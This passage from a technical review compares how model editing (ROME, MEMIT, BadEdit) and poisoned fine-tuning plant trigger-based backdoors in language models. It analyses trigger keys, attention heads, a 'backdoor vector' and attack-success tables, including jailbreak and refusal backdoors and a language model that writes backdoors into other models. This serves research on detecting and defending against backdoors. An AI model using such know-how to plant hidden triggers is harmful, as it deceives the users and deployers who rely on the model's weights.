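| 4. Ordinary key | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 r | 0 |
| 5. Trigger | (0.125, 0.875) | 1.00 r | 1.25 r |
| 6. Ordinary key | (0, 0.875) | 0.88 r | 0 |

The spillover halves in every round, and the row approaches (0, 1). ROME's row in the same example is about (0.01, 0.99), so training slowly reaches nearly the same result. This is expected because gradient descent on old and new pairs together ends at the least-squares solution if the keys stay fixed and the loss is the squared error of this matrix's output. MEMIT's formula computes that solution directly. The clean examples then serve the same purpose as C in that formula.

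This example covers only one layer and doesn't prove anything about whole networks. In a real model, the clean loss depends on the final prediction rather than this matrix's output, so it doesn't penalize spillover that has no effect on that prediction. Other layers can compensate for the spillover, and the keys change as training updates earlier layers. Clean examples also correct only the directions they contain, and the text sample used to compute C has the same limitation.

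Katz and colleagues came close to testing the missing correction. They multiplied the key by the target token's embedding and added the result to one MLP matrix of GPT-2 XL, without C or backpropagation. This worked as often as ROME on the edited prompt (99.4% for both). On similar prompts whose answers should have stayed the same, accuracy fell from 11.2% to 6.0%, compared with 10.9% after ROME and 5.6% after ordinary fine-tuning in the same layer.

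The uncorrected write also used a different layer and a cruder value than ROME, so C may not explain the whole gap. On general Wikipedia text, however, ROME did more damage. Average perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 94 to 137 after ROME but barely changed after the uncorrected write. ROME's results varied so widely that a few very bad edits probably account for the rise.

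Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real backdoor. In a pretraining experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on several batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. Afterwards, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the payload too, but text without such phrases did not. When clean training resumed, the similar phrases quickly became less likely to set off the payload, while the real trigger weakened only slowly. This fits the example if clean text mainly removes the part of the change that the trigger shares with other input.

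### Many steps in many matrices

Backpropagation computes a gradient for every trainable matrix, so a single poisoned example can change the attention heads, both matrices of each MLP and the token embeddings at once. Fine-tuning can therefore change how the model represents the trigger, which BadEdit cannot do in the layers below its edit. For example, fine-tuning can strengthen a neuron's response to the trigger by changing the first MLP matrix, whereas BadEdit has to use the neurons that already respond.

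Fine-tuning also takes many more steps than editing. BadEdit changes the weights in five rounds, while the largest of its baselines trains for three passes over 67,349 reviews, which takes thousands of steps at usual batch sizes. Each step adds outer products computed from keys and errors that earlier steps have altered, so the total change is not limited to a low rank unless a method such as LoRA restricts it.

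Most fine-tuning uses an adaptive optimiser such as Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Katz and colleagues point out that this scaling changes the rank of the update, so the count of one direction per token no longer applies.

Adam may also provide a rough substitute for C. A weight that multiplies a large number in most keys tends to have large gradients, so Adam shrinks its steps. In the example, ordinary keys have a typical size of 1 on the first axis and 0.1 on the second. If Adam's estimates came from those keys alone, its row would be proportional to (1, 10), and the large ordinary key would receive 0.9r instead of 5r. But Adam treats each weight separately, while C also accounts for numbers that vary together across keys. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters for backdoors.

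### BadEdit's comparison with fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that editing needs less data and does less damage than fine-tuning comes from the BadEdit experiments. Li and colleagues used both methods to plant their sentiment backdoor in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the table, CoQA is the share of exactly correct answers on the unrelated question-answering task.

| Model and method | Reviews used | ASR | CoQA | Weights changed |
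|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, original | – | 0% | 44.5% | – |
| GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning | 15 | 73.65% | 33.4% | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning | 67,349 | 99.37% | 31.6% | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning of early layers | 67,349 | 99.76% | 37.9% | 92 million |
| GPT-2 XL, BadEdit | 15 | 100% | 44.3% | 31 million |
| GPT-J, original | – | 0% | 55.6% | – |
| GPT-J, full fine-tuning | 15 | 95.02% | 37.5% | 6 billion |
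| GPT-J, full fine-tuning | 67,349 | 99.52% | 40.2% | 6 billion |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning of early layers | 67,349 | 99.11% | 41.4% | 600 million |
| GPT-J, BadEdit | 15 | 100% | 55.5% | 200 million |

The edit clearly did better on these models, but the comparison exaggerates how much data fine-tuning needs. In GPT-2 XL, 1,500 reviews already gave an ASR of 97%. In the runs with all the reviews, Li and colleagues poisoned half of them, far more than other studies have needed. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that made models write gibberish. The same number worked for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 documents were not enough.

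Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models overfitted in the runs with 15 reviews, and the models' accuracy on untriggered reviews supports this. Fine-tuned GPT-2 XL scored 50.92%, exactly what a model would score by calling every review in the test set positive. The clean reviews in the training set were all positive, so the model may well have learned to answer "negative" to the trigger and "positive" to everything else, without judging sentiment.

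Li and colleagues also didn't compare the CoQA scores with those of models fine-tuned on clean reviews, only with those of the original models. Training all the weights of a general language model to label short film reviews could damage its question answering even if none of the reviews were poisoned, so the drop of a quarter or more in GPT-2 XL can't be attributed to the backdoor. In the early-layer results, training fewer layers of GPT-2 XL on the same number of reviews did about half as much damage, which also suggests that the fine-tuning itself caused some of the drop.

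### Results on newer models

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021. Li and colleagues also applied BadEdit to Llama-2 and Falcon models and got an ASR of at least 92% on every task, but they didn't fine-tune those models for comparison. The larger models needed more examples. With 5 to 11, the ASR was considerably lower in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 than in GPT-2 XL, although 15 were enough for both. Larger models were also more robust to editing attacks in the *BackdoorLLM* tests. If editing needs more examples as models grow and poisoning does not, editing's data advantage should shrink, but no study has measured both on the same models.

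Fine-tuned backdoors work well in newer models if the payload is simple. *BackdoorLLM* used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on five kinds of poisoned data. Backdoors that made the models misjudge sentiment had an average ASR of 96 to 99%, but those that steered the tone of open-ended answers averaged only 33 to 57%. BadEdit's near-perfect scores come mostly from tasks with short, fixed answers, so they shouldn't be compared with results for harder payloads.

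With a proper control, the damage from fine-tuning looks much smaller. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned their Qwen model on clean news articles and then added the same backdoor in two ways. Accuracy on clean articles fell from 94.8% to 94.0% with poisoned full fine-tuning and to 94.5% with direct weight changes. The direct changes still did better, but only by half a percentage point. This comparison covers only the task the model was trained on, and the direct changes did not come from BadEdit.

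Much of fine-tuning's poor reputation for editing facts seems to come from how researchers set it up. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that in earlier comparisons, researchers had trained the model on each fact until it learned it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. When they instead went through all the facts repeatedly, as in normal training, the success rate of one standard baseline rose from 75% to nearly 100% for 1,000 facts in Llama-3 8B. Averaging gradients over several facts at a time then reduced the damage to the model's other abilities.

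The choice of weights also mattered. Yang and colleagues got almost perfect success by training nearly any single module, and training only the second MLP matrix in a later layer generally preserved the model's abilities best. Full fine-tuning did so badly that they dropped it from the study. Their final method beat the success rate of the best specialised editors by an average of 34%. BadEdit took two minutes on GPT-2 XL, while full fine-tuning took more than two hours, but this speed advantage may not hold against local training either. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Yang (2026) said the new method was about 50 times as fast as editors that locate a fact and then rewrite it.

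These results concern facts, often thousands of them, so they may not carry over to a single backdoor. But they suggest that the damage in the BadEdit comparison came more from training every weight on narrow data than from gradient descent itself. A fairer test would have BadEdit and well-configured training change the same one or three matrices.

Backdoors can also have side effects that benchmark accuracy doesn't show. Hughes, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and compared them with models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on three common benchmarks hardly changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. It also became easier to jailbreak the backdoored models, that is, to get them to answer requests they would normally refuse. Many tokens that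 Hughes and colleagues had never used as triggers also activated the backdoor, and in one Qwen model the real trigger ranked only around the middle of the candidates.

Direct edits can spill over in a similar way. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write backdoors into three recent models of up to 3 billion parameters, partly through rank-one changes. The first attempts raised the error rate on phrases resembling the trigger by 25 to 55 percentage points. After repeated testing, the increase was below 4 points, and general abilities stayed within 1.7 points of the original models. But the editing model had more than 700 labelled reviews, including some with phrases resembling the trigger. Liu and colleagues note that BadEdit was tested only on ordinary clean text, so it is unclear whether 15 examples are enough for an edit that ignores phrases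 that resemble the trigger.

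## How the model recognises the trigger

Knowledge editing writes only the last step of trigger detection into the model. The edited weights match a key that the unedited earlier layers compute, so detection depends on properties of that key that the edit can't change.

### What the edit needs from the key

For the model to recognise the trigger, the trigger's key must stay similar when the surrounding text changes, and must differ from the keys of other text. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expresses these two requirements as inequalities. It measures similarity as kᵀC⁻¹k\*, the numerator of the share s(k) in ROME's formula.

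Let P be the amount by which the full vector r raises the payload's logit relative to its closest rival. Let g be the smallest rise that makes the payload win, and h the largest rise that does no harm on other text. The requirements are then

s(k) ≥ g / P for the trigger's key in every context

|s(k)| ≤ h / P for every other key

Making r longer increases P, which makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder by the same factor. If some context lowers the trigger's share to 0.2, P has to be at least 5g, and an ordinary key with a share of 0.1 then receives half the rise the payload needs. A stronger payload vector therefore can't fully make up for an unstable key. Yan and colleagues derived their bounds for a simplified model in which the edited layer reaches the output through a single attention layer, so they describe a trade-off rather than exact thresholds.

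Researchers measured keys for 100 factual edits in Llama-2, on a scale where the original key scores 1. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text lowered the score to between 0.2 and 0.9. Rewording the subject's name or shuffling its tokens usually lowered it below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. Some pairs of different subjects, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, had keys that were too similar.

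The key seems to be what limits these edits. When Yan and colleagues replaced the model's own key with one from a small trained module, success on such altered prompts rose by up to 66 percentage points. The module also included a gate that switches the edit on for selected tokens, so the module is in effect a small learned detector.

Rewording matters less for a backdoor than for a fact, because an attacker can type the trigger the same way every time. The shuffling result may even help an attacker, since it suggests that the key depends on the order of the tokens. If so, the pretrained layers can recognise a phrase of several tokens without further training. But shuffling often changes the last token, which alone would change the key.

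Only the text before the trigger can change its key, because attention never draws on later positions. The key can therefore contain very little of the question. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that when two edits to GPT-J concerned different facts about the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the second edit interfered with the first.

### What BadEdit's experiments say about context

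BadEdit handles this variation by using several keys, each averaged over several added openings. Li and colleagues tested the edit with 1 to 15 example texts. In GPT-2 XL, the sentiment backdoor needed about 10, and a backdoor that made the model name the same language as anyone's mother tongue needed about 15. This fits the idea that one key can't cover every context, but each extra text also adds a value vector, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the extra keys.

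Tests with worked examples in the prompt give more direct evidence that the trigger's key is stable. The examples put much more text before the trigger, yet the sentiment backdoor still had an ASR of 100% in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Long contexts lowered some similarity scores in Llama-2 to 0.2, so either rare triggers have more stable keys than names do, or the edit delivers far more of the payload vector than it needs to.

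The experiments on the number of editing batches are harder to interpret, because a low ASR can mean either that the key didn't match or that it matched but the added vector was too weak. With two batches, two short phrases had an ASR of at least 96% as triggers for the sentiment backdoor but 0% for the mother-tongue backdoor. With five batches, their ASR for the mother-tongue backdoor rose to at least 97%. The model's ability to recognise a phrase shouldn't depend this much on the task, so the difference probably comes largely from the payload, since choosing between two labels is easier than producing one particular language name.

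*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) offers some support for Li and colleagues' view that the example texts conflict, although it is about editing facts. The text before a subject affects the value vector as well as the key, and the value vectors for different preceding texts were further apart after a MEMIT edit than before it. Editing can therefore amplify differences between contexts that it is supposed to ignore.

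### Factual edits that behave like triggers

If the key represents the subject and little of the question, the model might give the edited fact whenever someone mentions the subject. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* that this happens often. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college Microsoft's founder attended.

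They measured the average probability that a model gives to the edit's target on questions where the target is never the right answer. These are the results for GPT-J:

| Model | Other questions about the same subject | The same question about other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| ROME | 54.2% | 2.5% |
| MEMIT | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.5% | 56.5% |

After a ROME edit, the correct answer to other questions about the subject was more probable than the edit's target only 7% of the time, compared with 80% before the edit. The average for ROME therefore doesn't come from a few extreme cases.

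ROME and MEMIT take the key from the subject and overfit almost entirely to it. Plain fine-tuning also overfits to the question, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because it links the whole prompt to the target. Fine-tuned backdoors can overfit in the same way, but the clean examples in their training data can correct this.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes an example in which an edited model tended to answer with the edit's target whether or not the question contained a negation. The paper hypothesises that edits exploit shortcuts to the target answer without changing what the model knows.

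An ordinary factual edit therefore already works somewhat like a backdoor, with the subject's name as the trigger. The backdoor is weak, and it isn't hidden, because the subject's name appears in normal text. The tests also used factual questions, which give little evidence of what the edit does when the name appears in a story or a film review. BadEdit produces this side effect deliberately. Zhang and colleagues found that adding reworded versions of the edited fact made overfitting worse, perhaps because the model learned to give the target regardless of phrasing. A trigger has to work in the same way, and BadEdit's varied texts may have a similar effect.

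However, the key can't be the only cause of the overfitting, because Zhang and colleagues reduced it by changing how ROME searches for the value. They required the model's internal state after the edit to resemble that of an unedited model with the new fact in its prompt. This lowered the target's average probability on other questions about the subject from 54% to 10%, and the model still preferred the new fact to the old one in every direct test. The edited matrix presumably still responds to the subject in any question, but the vector it adds now seems to raise the target's probability mainly when the question is about the edited fact.

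### What fine-tuning can change

Unlike an edit, fine-tuning can also change the trigger's token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as input to the first layer). Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, provide some evidence on how much this matters. To compare methods for finding backdoors in a model's weights, they trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways.

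The model doesn't seem to need changes to its embeddings to recognise the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one version of their backdoor for harmful requests with LoRA, which left the embeddings unchanged, and it still had an attack success rate of 73%. In the fully fine-tuned models, they ranked 72,558 tokens by how far their embeddings had moved. The highest-ranked trigger token came between 40th and 8,106th, so training had usually moved the embeddings of many other tokens further.

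Fine-tuned detectors can also rely on concepts from pretraining. One backdoor made the model take a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him. Its attack success rate was 97% on prompts that called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that never appeared in the training data, so the model must have already known whom it referred to. ROME-type edits generalise less easily. For example, an edit about Slovenia can fail when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia". But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the Musk training data included several other ways to refer to him, such as "the Tesla CEO".

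### Learning to read the trigger without a backdoor

A fine-tuned model's weights may respond to the trigger simply because the trigger was in its training data. To test this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers.

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked at the matrices that take the residual stream as input, which they call readers. Gradient descent builds a matrix's updates from the vectors the matrix receives, so the directions to which a changed reader responds differently come from the training texts. The researchers extracted the four strongest such directions from each reader in a series of early layers. They then ran every token in the vocabulary through the fine-tuned model and ranked the tokens by how closely their vectors matched these directions.

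| Trigger and payload | ASR | Trigger's rank, backdoored model | Trigger's rank, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string; one hostile sentence, repeated | 100% | 811 | 106 |
| A string; remarks about whales | 94% | 112 | 150 |
| A rare word; compliance with harmful requests (LoRA) | 73% | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with full fine-tuning | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music; remarks about whales | 79% | 2 | 3 |
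| Elon Musk; negative views of him | 100% | 1 | 2 |

In the last four rows, the trigger ranks at or near the top whether or not the model has a backdoor. In the first two rows, payload words ("hate" and "whale") rank first in the backdoored models. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the readers also process the answers during training, and the same words recur in every triggered answer. Random directions ranked the triggers between about 3,400 and 19,400, so even the triggers' ranks in the first two rows are better than chance.

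The ranks compare tokens within one model, so they don't prove that the control responds to the trigger as strongly as the backdoored model does. The score also doesn't measure whether training strengthened or weakened the response. A control might have learned to ignore the trigger, an odd string that used to disrupt its output, and the trigger would still rank highly. Either way, a change in how a model processes the trigger isn't evidence of a backdoor unless the trigger also changes the answer.

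The experiment used only one model size and one training run per backdoor. Triggered examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data. In a large data set with few poisoned examples, the trigger might not appear among the strongest directions.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

Antoun and colleagues found a similar gap between recognition and control in the activations of the Gaperon models. Those models learned their backdoors during pretraining, so the results may not fully apply to backdoors learned through fine-tuning.

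They trained sparse autoencoders on three kinds of activation: attention output, MLP output and the residual stream. To find features that detect the trigger, they compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and samples of pretraining text. They then removed the best candidates from triggered prompts and, separately, added single features to prompts without a trigger. The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

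| Source of the features | Drop in French when removed | French when added | Drop in German when removed | German when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2 points | 2% | 1 point | 0% |
| MLP output | 2 points | 2% | 4 points | 0% |
| Residual stream | 79 points | 89% | 92 points | 0% |

All three sources had features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but only the features from the residual stream had much effect on the output language. In the strongest French case, removing these residual-stream features lowered the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%.

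Attention and MLPs may still play a part in recognition. Early attention heads have already assembled the trigger by layer 15, and the result is in the residual stream, so removing a feature from one later component's output leaves that earlier contribution in place.

Whether a feature controls the switch also depends on its layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing residual-stream features suppressed the switch through much of the early and middle layers. At layer 31, the candidate features only reflected the choice of language. Removing them didn't reduce French (its share rose from 71% to 77%), and adding them produced French at most 3% of the time. In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing features at layers 2 to 8 cut French by at least 80 percentage points. The largest cut for German in the same tests was 68 points, at layer 11.

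The German trigger was much easier to suppress than to imitate. Antoun and colleagues think this is because German made up less than 1% of the pretraining data. But when they trained autoencoders on text without triggers, one feature at layer 15 produced German on 93% of ordinary prompts. The model can evidently be pushed into German, so the shortage of German text can't be the whole explanation.

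Another possibility is that some features indicate that a trigger is present without specifying which one. In one of the most successful autoencoders, the same feature was the best detector for both triggers. Antoun and colleagues found such shared features in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the larger model, and in none of the 10 in the smaller one. However, both triggers consist of three Latin words, and neither comparison set was designed to include similar Latin phrases, so a feature could score almost perfectly by responding to unusual Latin.

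### What the two detectors share and where they differ

Edited and fine-tuned detectors both build on representations from pretraining, and both are separate from the payload. Zhang and colleagues kept ROME's key and removed most of the unwanted answers by changing the value. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models in which the components that read the trigger had adapted to it, but there was no hidden behaviour for it to switch on.

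The main difference is which part of the detector can be new. BadEdit can add only a new way to combine the numbers in an existing key and a new vector to write. By contrast, in one version of their whale backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream and left all those that write to it unchanged. The model still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and on no more than 1% of others. Its response to the trigger is new, but it has to act through vectors that the pretrained layers could already write.

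Ordinary fine-tuning can change both sides at once and spread recognition over many layers and positions, whereas an edit has to match the trigger at the trigger's own position.

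## How the trigger's signal reaches the output

An edit adds its payload vector at the trigger's position, but the model predicts the next token from the last position in the text. If the trigger is at the end of the text, these positions are the same, and the later layers only have to turn the vector into the right words. Otherwise, attention heads also have to copy the signal from the trigger's position to the last one. As the answer grows, the last position moves further from the trigger, and the heads have to copy the signal again or rely on information in the answer so far.

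### What an edit reuses by construction

An edit changes none of the attention heads that do this work. Suppose it changes one matrix in one layer. At the trigger's position, the residual stream after that layer would be h in the original model. In the edited model it is h + s(k)r, where r is the payload vector and s(k) is the share of it that the trigger's key receives. Let F stand for all the computation that follows, which still uses the pretrained weights. Then

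output of the edited model = F(h + s(k)r)

Other positions also receive small shares of r, but these have little effect if the edit is specific. Adding s(k)r to the original model's residual stream as it runs would produce the same output. BadEdit changes three layers, so reproducing its effect would require an addition at each of them.

The backdoor therefore necessarily reuses everything outside the edited matrices. This also limits the payload to outputs that the pretrained later layers will produce when given a suitable vector. If no such vector exists, the search for v\* fails, so the edit cannot be made.

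However, this argument is only about weights, and the same weights can behave differently on unusual input. A head that normally copies facts about people might pass on a vector unlike any it received in pretraining. Only measurements can show whether the payload takes an ordinary route to the output.

The argument is also limited as an account of fine-tuned backdoors. A small change is enough to get a payload out of pretrained layers, but training need not make that small change, because the poisoning loss has no penalty for changing weights unnecessarily. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, directly changing six weights was enough for a backdoor, while poisoned fine-tuning changed 214,748 weights and reached an ASR of 99.82%. They caution that six changes may not be enough for other triggers or starting models. Measuring how much a fine-tuned backdoor reuses the pretrained layers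 requires an experiment, such as restoring the original weights in the later layers and checking whether the payload still appears.

### The path of an edited fact

The most detailed work tracing edits looks at factual edits, not backdoors. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared ROME with fine-tuning a single MLP layer in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. They removed connections between components one at a time, kept those that mattered for the answer, and then used the logit lens to see where the answer appeared.

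In their main example, both methods taught the model that Intel created the Platform Controller Hub. Before the edit, one attention head in layer 15 attended to the word "controller" and copied it to the last position. After the ROME edit, the same head copied "Intel" instead. Yao and colleagues call this a mover head because it moves information from the subject's position to the end of the prompt. "Intel" rose in the ranking over several layers and came first by layer 15.

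Fine-tuning the first MLP layer had a more abrupt effect. "Intel" already had a high score in that layer's own output and immediately reached the top of the ranking. Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison with changes at layers 6, 12 and 18. With fine-tuning, the new answer's rank improved sharply at the changed layer, whereas with ROME it peaked a few layers later.

How the two methods work probably explains part of this difference. ROME ties its change to the key at the subject's last token, so an attention head has to carry the result to the end of the prompt. Fine-tuning can tie its change to any position, including the last one, where the new answer can affect the prediction directly. The logit lens may also exaggerate the delay after ROME, because it can miss a signal on its way to the output. Training one layer on one fact is also very different from ordinary poisoned fine-tuning.

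Later work found less of a contrast. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) compared four ways of giving GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B a new fact: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and stating the fact in the prompt. Using a set of 120 edits, they estimated how much each component's output raised or lowered the probability of the old and new answers. With all four methods, attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to promoting the new answer, while attention and MLPs together suppressed the old one.

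The fourth case is useful because it leaves the weights unchanged. If an edited model and an unedited model with the fact in its prompt promote the answer in broadly the same way, the edit probably uses an ordinary route for new information. Cao and colleagues also tested the route by shifting activations along the attention pathway in the middle and late layers, without changing any weights. This produced the new answer 99% of the time in both models. Shifting only the MLP outputs worked less well.

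The two studies can both be right, because a fine-tuned MLP may write the answer early and attention may still add to it later, by copying it from another position or reinforcing it. The averages in the later study are better evidence about typical edits than a few traced examples. But they show which components promote the answer, and these may not be the components that changed. For example, ROME and MEMIT change only MLPs, yet MLPs contributed very little to promoting the new answer in GPT-2 XL.

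### Attention drawn to the edit

An edit can also change how heads distribute their attention, even though it doesn't change the heads' weights. The attention a head gives a position depends partly on the residual stream there, which at the trigger now includes r, so a large r could draw more attention to the trigger. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) identifies this excess attention as the shared mechanism by which ROME and MEMIT edits succeed. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines the same tendency as a cause of edits affecting facts they shouldn't.

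Reused heads have limited capacity, and an edit may displace the information they carried before. After Yao and colleagues changed a designer's home country from France to China, the model also answered "China" when asked for the capital or currency of that person's home country. Before the edit, a mover head extracted the answer to the full question, but afterward it extracted "China". This is an error in a factual edit, but a backdoor could benefit from the same effect, because its payload has to override the output that the rest of the prompt would otherwise produce.

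An edit overrides the old answer but doesn't delete it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* describes the original facts as suppressed. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) studied edited models that returned to the old fact when the prompt changed, and traced part of the problem to particular heads in later layers that still brought the old fact to the last position. Removing those heads made the old answer less likely and the new one more likely. Ordinary behaviour can compete with an edited backdoor in a similar way. *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that an edit can determine how a safety-trained model's answer begins, while the model's intact refusal behaviour returns later in the same answer.

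### Attention heads in fine-tuned backdoors

Researchers have traced the signal's path directly in models with fine-tuned backdoors. Yu and colleagues trained three backdoors into Llama-2-7B-chat and three into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The payloads were a wrong label for certain news articles, a fixed refusal of ordinary requests, and compliance with harmful requests (the jailbreak backdoor).

The first experiments used probes on the residual stream at the last position. From layer 1 onward, the probes distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with 90 to 100% accuracy. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers, and from about layer 17 the probes were largely interchangeable, which suggests that the signal settles into a stable form. However, a probe might do equally well on a model without a backdoor, because the triggered prompts contain text that the clean ones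 lack.

The next experiment measured the effect of each attention head. Yu and colleagues averaged a head's output over triggered prompts, inserted the average into runs on clean prompts, and recorded how much more likely the payload became:

effect of a head = p(payload with the inserted output) − p(payload without it)

Here p is the geometric mean of the payload's per-token probabilities, which makes long and short payloads comparable. Most heads had almost no effect. The strongest raised the per-token probability of the fixed refusal in Llama-2 by about 20 percentage points.

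They then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero on triggered prompts. The table shows the ASR, in percent, after removing different numbers of heads.

| Payload and model | 0 heads | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, Llama-2 | 100.0 | 98.39 | 98.39 | 98.39 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 |
| Fixed refusal, Llama-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 |
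| Jailbreak, Llama-2 | 75.78 | 60.94 | 42.58 | 39.84 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 |
| Wrong label, Qwen2.5 | 91.94 | 90.32 | 91.94 | 90.32 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 |
| Fixed refusal, Qwen2.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.28 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 |
| Jailbreak, Qwen2.5 | 78.91 | 75.00 | 73.05 | 73.44 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 |

The paper's abstract states that removing about 3% of the heads, or roughly 32, is enough to cut the ASR by over 90%. That is true of two of the six backdoors, both in Llama-2. In Qwen2.5, the fixed-refusal backdoor still had an ASR of 90.62% with 32 heads removed, higher than with 16 removed. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues), a conference version of the work, repeats the claim in its abstract.

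Yu and colleagues found that a few heads can matter a great deal for some backdoors, but they scored only heads, so their results don't show that attention matters more than MLPs. They applied LoRA to all the attention matrices and all three MLP matrices in each layer, so training could have put the backdoor in either.

The results also don't show that training changed the important heads. After a ROME edit, heads carry the new answer to the output even though the edit didn't change any head's weights. A fine-tuned backdoor could work the same way, with changed MLPs writing a signal and largely unchanged heads moving it. Testing this would require restoring the important heads' original weights, because setting their outputs to zero also removes whatever they did before fine-tuning.

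*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling individual heads in the most critical layers lowered the ASR by 38 to 60%, depending on the trigger, whereas removing the top head had little effect on five of the six backdoors in the table above. However, a disabled head in *Backdoor Collapse* still produced an output, with its attention spread equally over every earlier position. This adds unselective information to the residual stream, which may disrupt the model more than removing the head's output does.

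### A vector that works like a switch

Yu and colleagues also combined the heads into a single "backdoor vector". They took the 32 highest-ranked heads, averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, and summed the averages:

V = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₃₂

They then added V to the residual stream at the last position of clean prompts, or subtracted it at the same position in triggered prompts. They made each change in one layer at a time and reported the layer where it worked best.

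| Model and payload | ASR on clean prompts with V added | ASR on triggered prompts | ASR on triggered prompts with V subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 48.39% | 100.0% | 1.61% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 66.02% | 100.0% | 4.69% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 85.16% | 75.78% | 0.39% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 100.0% | 91.94% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 48.05% | 100.0% | 25.00% |
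| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 26.56% | 78.91% | 55.86% |

Without V, the ASR on clean prompts was zero in all six cases. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads raised it to at most 7% and lowered the ASR on triggered prompts by at most about 10 percentage points. V therefore contains something specific to the backdoor, although it works much better for some payloads than for others. Yu and colleagues suggest that V is less effective in Qwen2.5 because groups of heads in that model share some parameters.

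The vector V had its largest effects in early and middle layers and almost none after layer 27. This means that later layers have to process V before it affects the output. If V only raised the scores of the payload's words, it should work in the last layers too.

Like the r of an edited backdoor, V is a fixed vector that leads to the payload when added to the residual stream at a single position, though V is added at the last position and r at the trigger's. The layers that respond to r are known to be the pretrained ones, but Yu and colleagues tested V in the backdoored models, where fine-tuning may have changed the later layers to respond to it. If V also produced the payload in the original model, that would be strong evidence that the fine-tuned backdoor reuses the pretrained layers.

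### What a lower attack success rate can hide

How much these interventions disable a backdoor depends on how one counts success. For the fixed refusal, Yu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if it contained the exact sentence from the training data, so the backdoor would appear disabled in a model that refused in slightly different words.

An independent replication of the fixed-refusal experiments removed 32 heads from Llama-2. About 65% of the responses to new triggered prompts then contained the exact refusal sentence, close to the original result, but about 99% were refusals of some kind. Many responses had only changed "I am sorry" to "We are sorry".

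Subtracting the vector also restored fewer normal answers than the ASR suggests. In the replication, another language model rated the responses to triggered prompts after the vector was subtracted at each model's best layer. It rated 30% of Llama-2's responses as good, compared with 66% expected without a backdoor. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 21% and 74%. The rater was about as accurate as the human who checked a sample of its decisions.

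In Llama-2, the 32 heads seem to affect the wording of the refusal more than the decision to refuse, so the signal for that decision must also travel through other components. However, in the replication, removing heads made both models refuse some harmless requests that contained no trigger. Some of the refusals on triggered prompts may therefore be caused by the removal rather than by what is left of the backdoor.

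The jailbreak results have the opposite problem. Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer to a harmful request contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, so even nonsense would have counted as a success. The drop to 3.52% in Llama-2 therefore means that the model went back to refusing. But it could have done so because the backdoor's signal was gone, or because removing heads makes this model refuse more often in general.

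### Neurons as well as heads

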